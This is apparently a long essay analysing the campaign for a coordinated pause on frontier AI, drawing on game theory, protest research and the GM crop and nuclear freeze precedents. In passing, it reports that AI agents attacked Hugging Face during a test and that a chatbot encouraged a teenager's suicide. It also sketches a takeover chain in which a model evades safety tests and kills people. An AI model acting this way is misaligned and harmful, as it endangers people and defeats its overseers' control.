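Suppose a company thinks that its rival will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better only when *p* is above 2/3. Two companies that would both prefer that both pause may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will pause.

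Now suppose racing alone pays 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of a huge market. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability. The company does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

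With a binding conditional pledge, each company instead decides whether to sign a promise to pause if the other signs too. If either refuses, both keep racing.

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company signs | 4 | 2 |
| Company refuses | 2 | 2 |

Signing never leaves the company worse off, and it benefits the company if the rival also signs. This holds whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5, because under a binding pledge no company races alone.

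This is a strong argument for the demand, but it also means a signature would prove little. An executive who has no intention of stopping could sign if he expected even one rival to refuse, and he would probably be right, because the demand covers every major developer in the world. The pledge would bind him only once somebody decided that the others had paused "credibly", and the group has not said who would decide.

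Suppose both companies sign and appear to stop, but there is a probability *q* that the rival is secretly still training. Pausing is then worth 4(1 − *q*), compared with 2 if both race openly, so the company should pause only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below one half. If racing alone is worth 3, the rival has no reason to cheat on a partner that has stopped, and inspectors mainly need to reassure people. If it is worth 5, the rival gains by cheating, and inspectors have to catch it early enough for someone to punish it.

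The companies would also have to agree on what a pause is. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company might call that a pause, but holding back a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the models attacked it during a test.

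### Did the executives say yes?

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On its page for the March protest, Stop the AI Race described this as its main request to Google DeepMind the previous September.

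The group had reason to be somewhat satisfied, but Hassabis had not met the demand it was making by then. It wanted a public commitment to carry out a pause, and he signed nothing and said only that he would probably advocate one. He also answers to Pichai, so he may not be able to commit Google by himself. In terms of the game, he said he preferred 4 to 2, which the game already assumes.

Hassabis became more specific in July. Semafor reported that he wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before release. If it found major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown. Unlike his answer at Davos, this would give an outside body a role in starting a slowdown. But developers would slow down only after the body found major risks, while Trazzi wants them to stop as soon as the others agree.

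Amodei has become more open to a coordinated slowdown but has rejected a pause. He said at Davos that a deal for rivals to slow down together would be very difficult to enforce, Transformer reported. The following month he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. But in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November sequel, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

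Amodei has not met the demand, and his second adjective suggests that he doesn't want to. Making the pledge involves no sacrifice only for someone who thinks a shared pause is at least as good as a shared race. He rejects a pause for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The pledge takes effect only if every major lab in the world stops, including those in China, so the first reason is not a good objection to it. The other two are objections to any pause, and no promise from a rival would answer them. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

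Amodei refused the pause, but he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The evaluators had started work by November. A conditional pause needs a similar way to check compliance, which Hassabis did not offer when he gave his hesitant yes. Evaluators with this access at every major developer could report whether training had stopped.

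Altman's response was closer to Amodei's than to Trazzi's demand. He had said in July that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. In September he agreed with Amodei about pacing frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither his reply nor Musk's "Dario is right" fully endorsed Amodei's plan. Altman didn't promise to pause if others did. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI admits evaluators, but that commitment doesn't limit the speed of its work.

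Some of their staff have been more direct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared minimum safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The employees who appealed to the American government in July were more cautious. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

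Critics thought even this was evasive. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei might be sincere but noted that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should police itself.

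Executives can use the game to partly answer Sinofsky, since a company that stops alone gets the worst payoff. But that is no reason to refuse to sign a promise that takes effect only when the others stop, so anyone who says he would like to pause but can't do it alone should be willing to sign. Campaigners could reasonably make this argument to Hassabis and Altman, and ask what evidence they would accept that a rival had paused. The argument would be less useful with Amodei, who says openly that he doesn't want a pause.

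Competition law may also be an obstacle, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break it. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. In September, however, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier labs to coordinate on pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

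### One word to organise around

PauseAI knows that it is unlikely to get a treaty soon. Its leaders defend the demand for one partly as a way to build a movement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they argue that people cannot rally behind a "carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They call the pause an instrument for preventing catastrophe and say they would support a better one if it appeared. They also think that dismissing a pause as impossible is self-fulfilling, because it discourages people from trying.

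PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, gives another reason for making a precise demand, unrelated to recruitment. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* and the discussion around it, he argues that politicians would find it harder to capture a movement with such a demand. A vague movement against AI might, for example, end up supporting a party's quarrel with technology companies. He says PauseAI's real product is a large group of people who understand the danger and could also support an international agency or agreed limits on what AI may do.

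Cress and Snow's findings give some support to this preference for a clear remedy. But van Zomeren and his colleagues found that volunteers are more likely to act if they believe they can succeed, so it matters whether the remedy looks achievable. Volunteers who spend every Saturday asking for a pause probably want to get it, even if their leaders can think of it as a means to another end.

Some critics think a pause would be good policy but doubt that many people would march for one. They suggest simpler messages, such as that the technology is dangerous or could hurt children, and other concrete demands that would slow development without using the word "pause". In the United States, though, even the simpler messages can sound partisan, since talk of injustice can come across as left-wing and an appeal to protect children as conservative.

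Successful campaigners haven't always softened their demands. Campaigners against GM crops and nuclear power openly opposed those technologies, and some won bans or long moratoriums. A pause is milder than what they wanted. But their success is little evidence of whether "pause" is the right demand. Researchers could test that by presenting people with the same policy under different names.

The criticism is more persuasive about what campaigners could win in the meantime. PauseAI's own 2024 proposal includes two smaller measures: a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, and liability for developers when people use their models to commit crimes. Both would probably slow development somewhat, and the first would appeal to the illustrators who marched in London. PauseAI has also begun breaking the treaty into steps. In September 2026, Fournes suggested that campaigners ask Andy Burnham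 to announce that Britain would convene a summit on a pause treaty. Britain could announce this without waiting for other countries, and everyone would know whether it had.

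## Companies or governments as targets

Campaigns with a few hundred volunteers have to choose their targets carefully. They can protest outside an AI company's office, and its chief executive could order staff to stop a training run. A government can stop every company in its territory, but its ministers or legislators will first hear from many people who want the opposite. Michaël Trazzi's group started with the companies, ControlAI has always targeted lawmakers, and PauseAI targets both.

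### What makes a target vulnerable

Activists have long protested against businesses as well as governments. The sociologist Sarah Soule found that nearly 18% of the American protests that the New York Times covered between 1960 and 1990 targeted at least one business.

In *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy*, Walker, Martin and McCarthy (2008) compared protests against the state, companies and universities, using the same newspaper and period. They looked at where each target was vulnerable and whether it could respond by repressing protesters, making protest easier or turning it into a routine. Governments can use police to repress protest, and permits and public hearings to make it easier or routine. A company can call the police, but it has no elections or hearings to offer protesters. Walker and colleagues had reported in a 2006 conference paper that activists used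 more varied and less conventional tactics against companies and universities than against the state. AI protesters fit this pattern fairly well. They have gone on hunger strike outside company offices but made appointments to see members of Congress.

Soule and Brayden King tried to measure what a protest costs a company. They took 342 protests against publicly traded American companies between 1962 and 1990, again from the New York Times, and asked whether the share price did worse than expected. From 239 earlier days of trading, they estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the market. The "abnormal return" on a given day is then

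*R* − (*a* + *bM*)

where *R* is the company's actual return, *M* is the market's, and *a* and *b* describe the company's usual pattern. If a share normally moves exactly with the market, and one day the market gains 2% while the share gains 1%, the abnormal return is −1%. Investors often hear about a protest in advance, so King and Soule added up these daily figures from 20 days before each protest to five days after it.

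On average, shares did about 1% worse than expected. But some protests coincided with other company news, such as a lawsuit or an earnings announcement. For the 274 protests that didn't, the average shortfall was 0.4%, at the edge of statistical significance.

The subject of the protest made a bigger difference. Protests about labour cost companies roughly four percentage points more than protests about most other things, and protests about consumer issues cost them over five points more. Environmental and moral complaints had no clear effect. Longer newspaper articles were associated with bigger falls, but the number of protesters, the number of organisations and whether they called a boycott didn't matter. Companies that had already had a lot of press coverage suffered less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

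These results are encouraging for campaigns that can gather only 150 protesters, if a newspaper covers the protest at length. They are less encouraging for campaigns about extinction, which is neither a labour nor a consumer issue, and for campaigns against OpenAI and Google, which get more press than almost any other company.

A falling share price can lead to a concession, but it isn't one itself. In 1991 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed its gay and lesbian employees. Activists protested and called a boycott, and in one month the return on the company's shares was 26% below what was expected, although there was no sign of lost sales. Shareholders then proposed a resolution to make the company adopt a non-discrimination policy.

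*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011), a later study of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005, separated a boycott's damage to a company's finances from its damage to the company's image through the press. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more news coverage but didn't directly lower the share price. King cites earlier estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession, mainly by threatening the company's reputation.

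Such concessions can disrupt a company's business very little. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement it considered racist, Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses, but it went on selling cars. Campaigners who ask OpenAI to pause are asking for more, because OpenAI would have to give up its next product.

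### How campaigners closed Europe to GM crops

The European campaign against genetically modified crops is the best precedent for a bigger win. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on its history and surveyed six expert historians, so this part of the work is much better supported than the advice about slogans.

Scientists had produced a genetically modified (GM) plant by 1982. Environmental groups questioned the technology's safety during the 1980s, but most Europeans had never heard of it, and Europe had almost no rules about it before 1990. In March 1996, GM crops arrived in Europe just as the scandal over mad cow disease broke. In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. News coverage of GM food grew and became more hostile, although neither mad cow disease nor cloning had anything to do with GM soya.

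Harrison calls these "trigger events", the activist Bill Moyer's term for shocking, well-publicised incidents that make people notice a social problem. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* recounts that shoppers then learned, in 1997 and 1998, that supermarkets were selling unlabelled processed food made with GM soya. Even people with no opinion about genetics could object to being sold it without being asked.

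The European campaign against genetically modified crops had an obvious villain in Monsanto, an American company that spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. A small group of activists dressed as superheroes took over its headquarters. Others destroyed test crops, often secretly, to make experiments more expensive, and one British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

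Friends of the Earth used leaflets and the press to put pressure on supermarkets, because Monsanto was never going to withdraw its own seeds just because people called it "Monsatan". Iceland, a British supermarket chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major supermarkets had followed by spring 1999. They didn't have to agree with the activists to do this. GM ingredients made food slightly cheaper but did nothing else for shoppers, so a supermarket lost very little by dropping them. Once Iceland had moved, its competitors also had to worry about being the last shop selling "Frankenfood".

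In 1997, several national governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Green parties, which sympathized with the protesters, were in government in several countries. In June 1999, five member states refused to approve any new GM crops, creating a de facto moratorium. Harrison dates its end to 2002, but the EU did not approve another GM product until 2004. Even in 2018, European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

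The campaign against GM foods is evidence that protest can stop a technology, but scientists generally consider these foods safe, so it is not evidence that the protesters were right to oppose them.

Other scholars broadly agree with Harrison about what happened but give supermarkets a bigger role. Harrison thought supermarkets' decisions reinforced a trend towards regulation that the national bans had started. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, argues that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason for the movement's success. The first bans came before the supermarket chain Iceland made its announcement, which supports Harrison's account. But the British market closed even though the government was promoting GM technology. Supermarkets therefore probably mattered most where the government was unsympathetic to the movement, which makes their role especially relevant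 to campaigners in the United States.

The American campaign against GM food had a hated company as its target and a good nickname, but these were not enough. It is the kind of negative case that Benford wanted researchers to study. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, found that the American movement was similar to the British one but had a negligible effect. They explain this by the chain of businesses between the seed company and the shopper, including how those businesses were organised and what they believed about their customers. Some other scholars put more weight on moral values and cultural identity, which they think made Europeans more receptive to moral arguments about food.

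### Who could drop a frontier model?

AI campaigns have no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets. OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly to the public through their own websites, and most businesses that might stop dealing with them have strong reasons to continue.

| Who could refuse | What they could refuse | Why it is harder than dropping GM soya |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | To offer ChatGPT or Claude | Users can open either in a web browser |
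| Cloud companies | To supply computing power | Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in AI developers, and Google is one |
| Nvidia | To sell chips for training | It would give up a large part of its own income |
| Employers, schools and hospitals | To buy frontier models | They would lose something useful while others kept it |
| Local councils | To permit a data centre | The developer can build elsewhere and keep using existing ones |

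An institution gives up a technology more readily when it has an alternative. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, and found that the availability of alternatives was one of several factors that affected the outcome. The cases were well-documented and mostly prominent, so they can't be used to estimate how often such challenges succeed. In one case, the British government withdrew its algorithm for grading school-leavers' exams after students protested. It could let teachers award the grades instead, much as a supermarket could buy ordinary soya.

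A pause would leave customers with a decent alternative too, because they could keep the models they already have. A hospital could promise not to buy a more capable model until developers had shown that it was safe, and would give up only an improvement it had never used. This is probably the closest AI campaigners could get to the supermarkets' decision, but competition between customers would work against them. Iceland's rival supermarkets worried about selling GM food when others had stopped, whereas a law firm would worry about refusing a better model when other firms had bought it.

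### Customers and investors

In 2023 Harrison gave three reasons why campaigns against AI companies were unlikely to stop development. The companies were not building models for short-term profit, since OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 while developing ChatGPT. AI had too many uses for a boycott to be practical. And many people used the models without paying, so a company would lose less if they left.

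The first reason no longer holds up well. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and they depend on that revenue, or on investors' confidence that it will grow, to pay for their next models. A company that expects to lose money for years can still be very sensitive to losing customers. The second reason may be stronger now, because someone who cancels a ChatGPT subscription may still use an OpenAI model in software their employer buys. The third still holds for people who have never paid.

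QuitGPT has targeted OpenAI in 2026 by urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its members joined Trazzi's San Francisco protest in March, according to Futurism. The boycott has not led OpenAI to agree to a pause. The company halted some training that summer, but that was after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Boycotts can cost companies money. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) gives the example of Fruit of the Loom, which lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. But boycotting one AI developer is less useful to a pause campaign if customers switch to another. Shoppers who left one supermarket for another that had dropped GM food reduced the demand for GM soya, whereas someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude moves the demand for frontier models to another developer, which can spend the subscription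 on training.

A boycott could avoid this if its organisers asked people to switch to the first developer to promise to pause if the others did. That would give one company a reason to sign and the rest a reason to worry, as Iceland's decision did. But customers would need to care a lot about the promise, and many would presumably stay with the model they liked best.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, which gives campaigners a new opportunity to influence investors. If the company is worth $2 trillion, a fall of 1%, the average in King and Soule's full sample, would be $20 billion. But it would be easy to miss, because technology companies' shares often move that much in a day. King and Soule's results suggest that complaints about workers or harm to customers would worry investors more than complaints about extinction. Even investors who take extinction seriously have a financial reason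 to oppose a pause.

### Hunger strikes and appeals to staff

Hunger strikers put moral and reputational pressure on a company's leaders and appeal to employees who walk past them on the way to work, but they don't reduce the company's sales. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began his 30-day strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco, and Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind in London.

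Futurism judged that Reichstadter's strike had failed, since Anthropic went on developing Claude. The London strike had a smaller aim, which Demis Hassabis partly met four months later when he answered a question about a conditional pause with a hesitant "I think so". The strike may have made him think about the question, but nobody has shown that he would have answered differently if Trazzi had not gone on strike.

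Companies are difficult targets for a hunger strike. A government that holds a hunger striker in prison is responsible for him, and has to release him, force-feed him or explain his death. Anthropic had no such duty towards a hunger striker on the pavement, so it could wait.

Employees are a more promising audience because a company can't easily do without them. Africanews reported that protesters at the San Francisco march in September 2026 asked staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for internationally agreed limits. The usual precedent is the employee protest against Project Maven, in which Google helped the American Defense Department use AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. After the project became public in March 2018, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it, and in June Google announced it would not renew the contract.

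The Google employees won within three months, but they had asked for much less than a pause. Google could drop one military contract and continue nearly all its other work. Employees who signed the letter didn't risk making their own jobs unnecessary, whereas researchers who train frontier models might if they called for a pause.

German drug companies faced a challenge closer to their main business when activists protested against biotechnology. Weber, Rao and Thomas, in *From Streets to Suites* (2009), found that the protests weakened the technology's champions inside the companies, divided company leaders and made investment look more uncertain. Some of the companies moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany. This is encouraging for protesters, but only some companies did so, and a company that gives up projects at home may still pursue them abroad.

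The German case also suggests a problem with asking staff to quit. Protesters had some influence there because people inside the companies disagreed about the technology. If every worried researcher left Anthropic, only the least worried would remain, and Anthropic could recruit more like them. But news of a single departure can reach a huge audience, as Jacob Coxon's did, and a company that lost enough senior researchers at once might have to delay a model. Worried employees who stay can put public pressure on their employers, as more than 1,100 did with their letter in July. An appeal to "quit or speak up" would probably suit more of them than an appeal to quit.

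### What lawmakers have done

Governments have power that companies lack, and campaigners have had some success in getting politicians' attention. ControlAI asks the lawmakers it briefs to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. This was an achievement for a small organisation, but it did not oblige the British government to act, and regulation need not include a pause.

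PauseAI UK has worked in a similar way on about £100,000 a year. In October 2025 it held a screening in Parliament of Trazzi's documentary about a defeated Californian AI bill. In December it helped bring about a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on laws. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. It has since proposed amending a cybersecurity bill so that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would hear about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. It has also begun campaigning for a law on developers' liability.

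The group's most interesting claim is that it influenced Google, which had not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. PauseAI UK organised a letter of complaint that some 60 politicians signed in August 2025, and a couple of months later the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, since a company has good reason to listen to legislators who could regulate it. But the timing doesn't prove that it did, and Google might have given access anyway. The institute's access did not delay the model.

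PauseAI US arranged for at least 60 volunteers to meet congressional staff in Washington during a 2026 conference. The volunteers asked for an international treaty and public statements about extinction, and offered a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks as a more moderate alternative. One local organiser described contacting his representative's office for weeks until it was persuaded. Another volunteer thought his own meetings had gone well but admitted it was hard to tell, because being friendly is part of a staffer's job.

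PauseAI UK would eventually like 10,000 dedicated volunteers and about 20 in every constituency. Its model is the American sugar lobby. A politician who had opposed the lobby recalled that his phone didn't stop ringing for five weeks, as people who made pumps, plugs and boxes for sugar factories called him. Those callers thought they were about to lose their jobs. If a pause ever came close to passing, the people who build data centres and sell AI software would have the same reason to call to oppose it.

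Party competition helped the campaign against GM crops because Green parties had made the issue their own and some were in government. Harrison thought the lack of such allies was the main obstacle to a pause in 2023. Campaigners now have Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar as allies, but neither belongs to the party that controls Congress. A party also has to see some advantage in adopting a cause, and many pause campaigners want theirs to stay bipartisan. If both parties are mildly sympathetic, neither will lose many votes by doing nothing.

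Courts can act without waiting for an election, but they usually need a plaintiff who has already been harmed. A copyright case can make training more expensive, and a bereaved family can win damages, but it is much harder to sue over a death that may never happen. A court may also be unable to enforce its judgment against a company based abroad. Pi and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, did not comply with European privacy fines when it had no offices or assets in the EU. Britain has more power over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, than over a developer that merely has British customers.

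Activists have won their clearest victories over local permits. Besides the moratorium in Seattle, Pi and colleagues mention data centres that activists blocked in Indiana and Missouri. King and Soule describe an even larger victory at Shoreham on Long Island, where a utility company wanted to open a nuclear power plant. Residents supported it at first. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, activists shifted the discussion from energy efficiency to safety and emergency plans. Costs rose until the company abandoned the project.

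Shoreham's owners couldn't move their plant to another state, but an AI developer can often choose a different site before construction starts, and can train its next model in existing data centres. Campaigners would have to win in many places before developers ran short of computing power. Local refusals still make expansion slower and more expensive, and unlike a treaty, each refusal has an effect even if the next county approves a data centre.

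In September 2026, Trazzi's march ended outside San Francisco's City Hall, where protesters asked Mayor Daniel Lurie and the city's supervisors to declare an emergency over AI. Africanews reported no answer from either. The demand was easy to understand, and the city could have granted it within days. But a city can't forbid OpenAI from training a model on computers in another state, so the declaration would have been mainly a message to Congress and the newspapers.

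### Are office protests really meant for governments?

Protests outside AI company offices may also be aimed at legislators. Soule observes that American protests about corporations have often been directed at the government, to get more regulation. On this view, marchers go to OpenAI's office to show legislators that voters care, so it doesn't matter much whether Sam Altman is there.

PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind fits this view well, since it went from protesting outside the company to the politicians' letter within three months. Trazzi's marchers likewise kept returning to the same companies while their demands shifted towards a treaty, which only governments can sign.

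The choice of place also makes sense if campaigners want to reach politicians through the press. At the Washington conference, PauseAI US protested outside the Capitol, and one participant noticed that few passers-by paid attention because protests are so common there. But a small protest in May 2023 at University College London, where Altman was speaking, made news around the world. Journalists were already following him, and he had met the British prime minister the day before.

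But some activists seek promises from companies as a second choice, because they have given up on getting a law from the government. Walker and McCarthy (2009), in *Economies of Contention*, describe an argument that American groups turned to companies as their political opportunities shrank, though they noted that nobody had yet tested it. Trazzi gave a similar reason in September, when he said that industry leaders had asked the American government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them.

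The hunger strikers and the marchers who asked staff to quit wanted something from the companies themselves and weren't lobbying the government indirectly. But the case for addressing the government is stronger when the demand is a pause, because a single company can't deliver one. A politician who sees people asking Altman for a promise may reasonably think the matter is between the protesters and Altman. Protesters who want a law would do better to bring a politician to a protest at OpenAI's offices, or at least to write the name of the bill they want on their placards.

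## A demand that several countries must meet

No government can bring about a worldwide pause alone. Neither Congress nor the British Parliament could order a developer in China to pause, so at least two governments would have to agree, as well as several companies. That makes it harder for campaigners to say who is to blame and for volunteers to believe that their protest matters.

### Seven developers

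If a pause required seven developers to agree, and each had a 90% chance of agreeing whatever the others did, the chance that all seven would agree would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The campaign would be slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each developer was very likely to agree. For a 90% chance that all seven would agree, each would have to be about 98.5% likely to do so.

Protesters can also influence only some of the seven companies. If five were American and two Chinese, an American movement that made certain all five American companies complied would raise the probability that all seven comply from 0.48 to 0.81, but it could do nothing about the Chinese companies. A group that made certain only one company complied would raise the probability to just 0.53.

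In practice the decisions would not be independent, especially if developers made conditional promises and so watched one another. All seven would agree 90% of the time if a shared doubt meant they always refused together, but only 30% of the time if each had its own reason to refuse and no two ever refused at once. The 0.48 figure is therefore not a forecast, though it illustrates why the demand is hard to win.

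### Short causal chains

Activists have often won campaigns that crossed borders. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied networks that campaigned on subjects such as human rights, rainforests and violence against women. They argued that such networks do particularly well when they oppose bodily harm to vulnerable people and can trace a short, clear causal chain from the harm to somebody responsible. A torturer, for example, is plainly responsible for a prisoner's injuries. Activists also managed to blame the World Bank for the effects of projects it had funded, but found it much harder to blame the International Monetary Fund for food riots, because the chain was longer and governments negotiated with the fund in private.

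Women's networks are one of Keck and Sikkink's main examples. According to adambrown.info's summary of their book, the networks drew more attention once they took up violence against women as a human rights issue than campaigns about suffrage, discrimination and equality ever had. Keck and Sikkink suggested that concern about bodily harm may be instinctive and common to many cultures, which would help a campaign that must persuade people in several countries.

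Extinction would involve bodily harm, but it has no victims yet, and everyone would be equally vulnerable. The causal chain is also long. An executive approves a training run, the model acquires aims that nobody intended, safety tests miss them, the model gets access to outside computers, and it finds a way to kill people. Experts dispute several of these steps. Campaigners also can't say who would be responsible, because they don't know which company would build the fatal model, or in which country.

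Some present harms, such as the suicide of a teenager whom a chatbot had encouraged, fit the pattern better, but they don't lead directly to a demand that China could help meet.

### The nuclear freeze

Keck and Sikkink described what tends to work, but the American movement against nuclear war in the early 1980s makes it hard to treat their account as a rule. Huge numbers of people marched against a war that had not happened, and they asked for something that only two rival governments could provide.

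In 1979, several American peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, urged them to ask the Soviet Union to stop too. If they did, she told them, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She later told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

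Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" asked both countries for "an immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons, as quoted in *The SDI*, a study of the movement's later troubles. The freeze also covered missiles and new aircraft designed to carry the weapons. It would have kept the existing balance, so neither side had to fall behind. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) adds that each side was to be able to verify the halt and that reductions would follow.

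The Call attracted little attention until November 1980, when voters in three state senate districts in Massachusetts backed a freeze on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York's Central Park, then the largest political demonstration in American history. Nine of the ten states that voted on freeze measures that year approved them. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed another by 278 to 149 in May 1983. This resolution was not binding, and the Senate never passed it. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile.

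The two superpowers never adopted the freeze, and historians disagree about whether the movement achieved anything else. Lawrence Wittner, who has written a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, credits activists with pushing Reagan towards arms control. By April 1982, Reagan was saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. John Lewis Gaddis gives Reagan more of the credit and sees his military build-up as part of a strategy for ending the Cold War. Others emphasise Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and needed to spend less on weapons. The White House worried about the freeze campaign, but this doesn't show that Reagan would otherwise have refused to sign a treaty in 1987.

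The political scientist David Meyer thought sympathetic politicians had weakened the nuclear freeze movement by making its demand vaguer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) credited Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield with giving the freeze its political form. It also gave "ironic" credit to the Reagan administration for provoking the revolt, partly through its "bizarre rhetoric" about nuclear war. Pause campaigners may benefit similarly when AI executives talk about extinction.

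| | Nuclear freeze | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | In the future, but people had seen pictures of Hiroshima | In the future, with no comparable pictures |
| Who had to agree | Two governments, which owned the weapons | At least two governments, and the companies that own the models |
| Who was ahead | Roughly equal, though Reagan disputed this | The United States, by most accounts |
| How to check | Satellites could count missile silos and instruments could detect large tests, but production was harder to see | Inspectors could find large data centres, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing |
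| Who would give something up | Mainly the armed forces and weapons makers | Developers, investors and people who want better models |
| What a local group could win | A vote at a town meeting or a state ballot | A city's declaration of support, or a local limit on data centres |

The nuclear freeze campaign fits half of Keck and Sikkink's account. It could point to no recent victims in the United States, but the causal chain from a leader ordering an attack to missiles killing people was short. Everyone also knew which two governments had the weapons. The harms that AI campaigners describe involve a longer causal chain and more culprits.

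American protesters could not put much pressure on Moscow, but evidently this did not stop them from protesting. They could campaign in their own towns, where winning a vote was a visible success even though it did not freeze any weapons. Many also belonged to churches and peace groups that existed before the campaign. Pause campaigners could copy the local votes more easily than they could create such groups. But the success of Forsberg's slogan is weak evidence for choosing a bilateral demand, because the freeze became a mass movement only after Reagan took office and frightened people.

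### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages. Opponents of an AI pause make a similar objection about China. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that banning superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). He pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American developers needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

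A serious objection to a freeze by Congress alone, which Irreplaceable's marchers wanted in October, is that developers in other countries could continue. Many pause campaigners accept this. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a web page for readers of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects a ban by one country because people elsewhere would carry on until somebody built a deadly AI.

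Their first reply is to make the pause conditional, much as Forsberg did. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who attended the San Francisco rally on 14 November, told AFP that if only Anthropic slows, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows, China does. The Greek news site Enikos carried his remarks. A conditional demand may also attract people who dislike vague protests. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he joined the group's July march because the "elegance" of its condition impressed him, and that he would have stayed away from one about "AI BAD".

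A conditional pause answers the objection that America would stop while China openly continued. Either country could still cheat. American opponents of a pause tend to mention only Chinese cheating, but Chinese leaders would presumably want inspectors in Virginia as much as Americans would want them in Guizhou.

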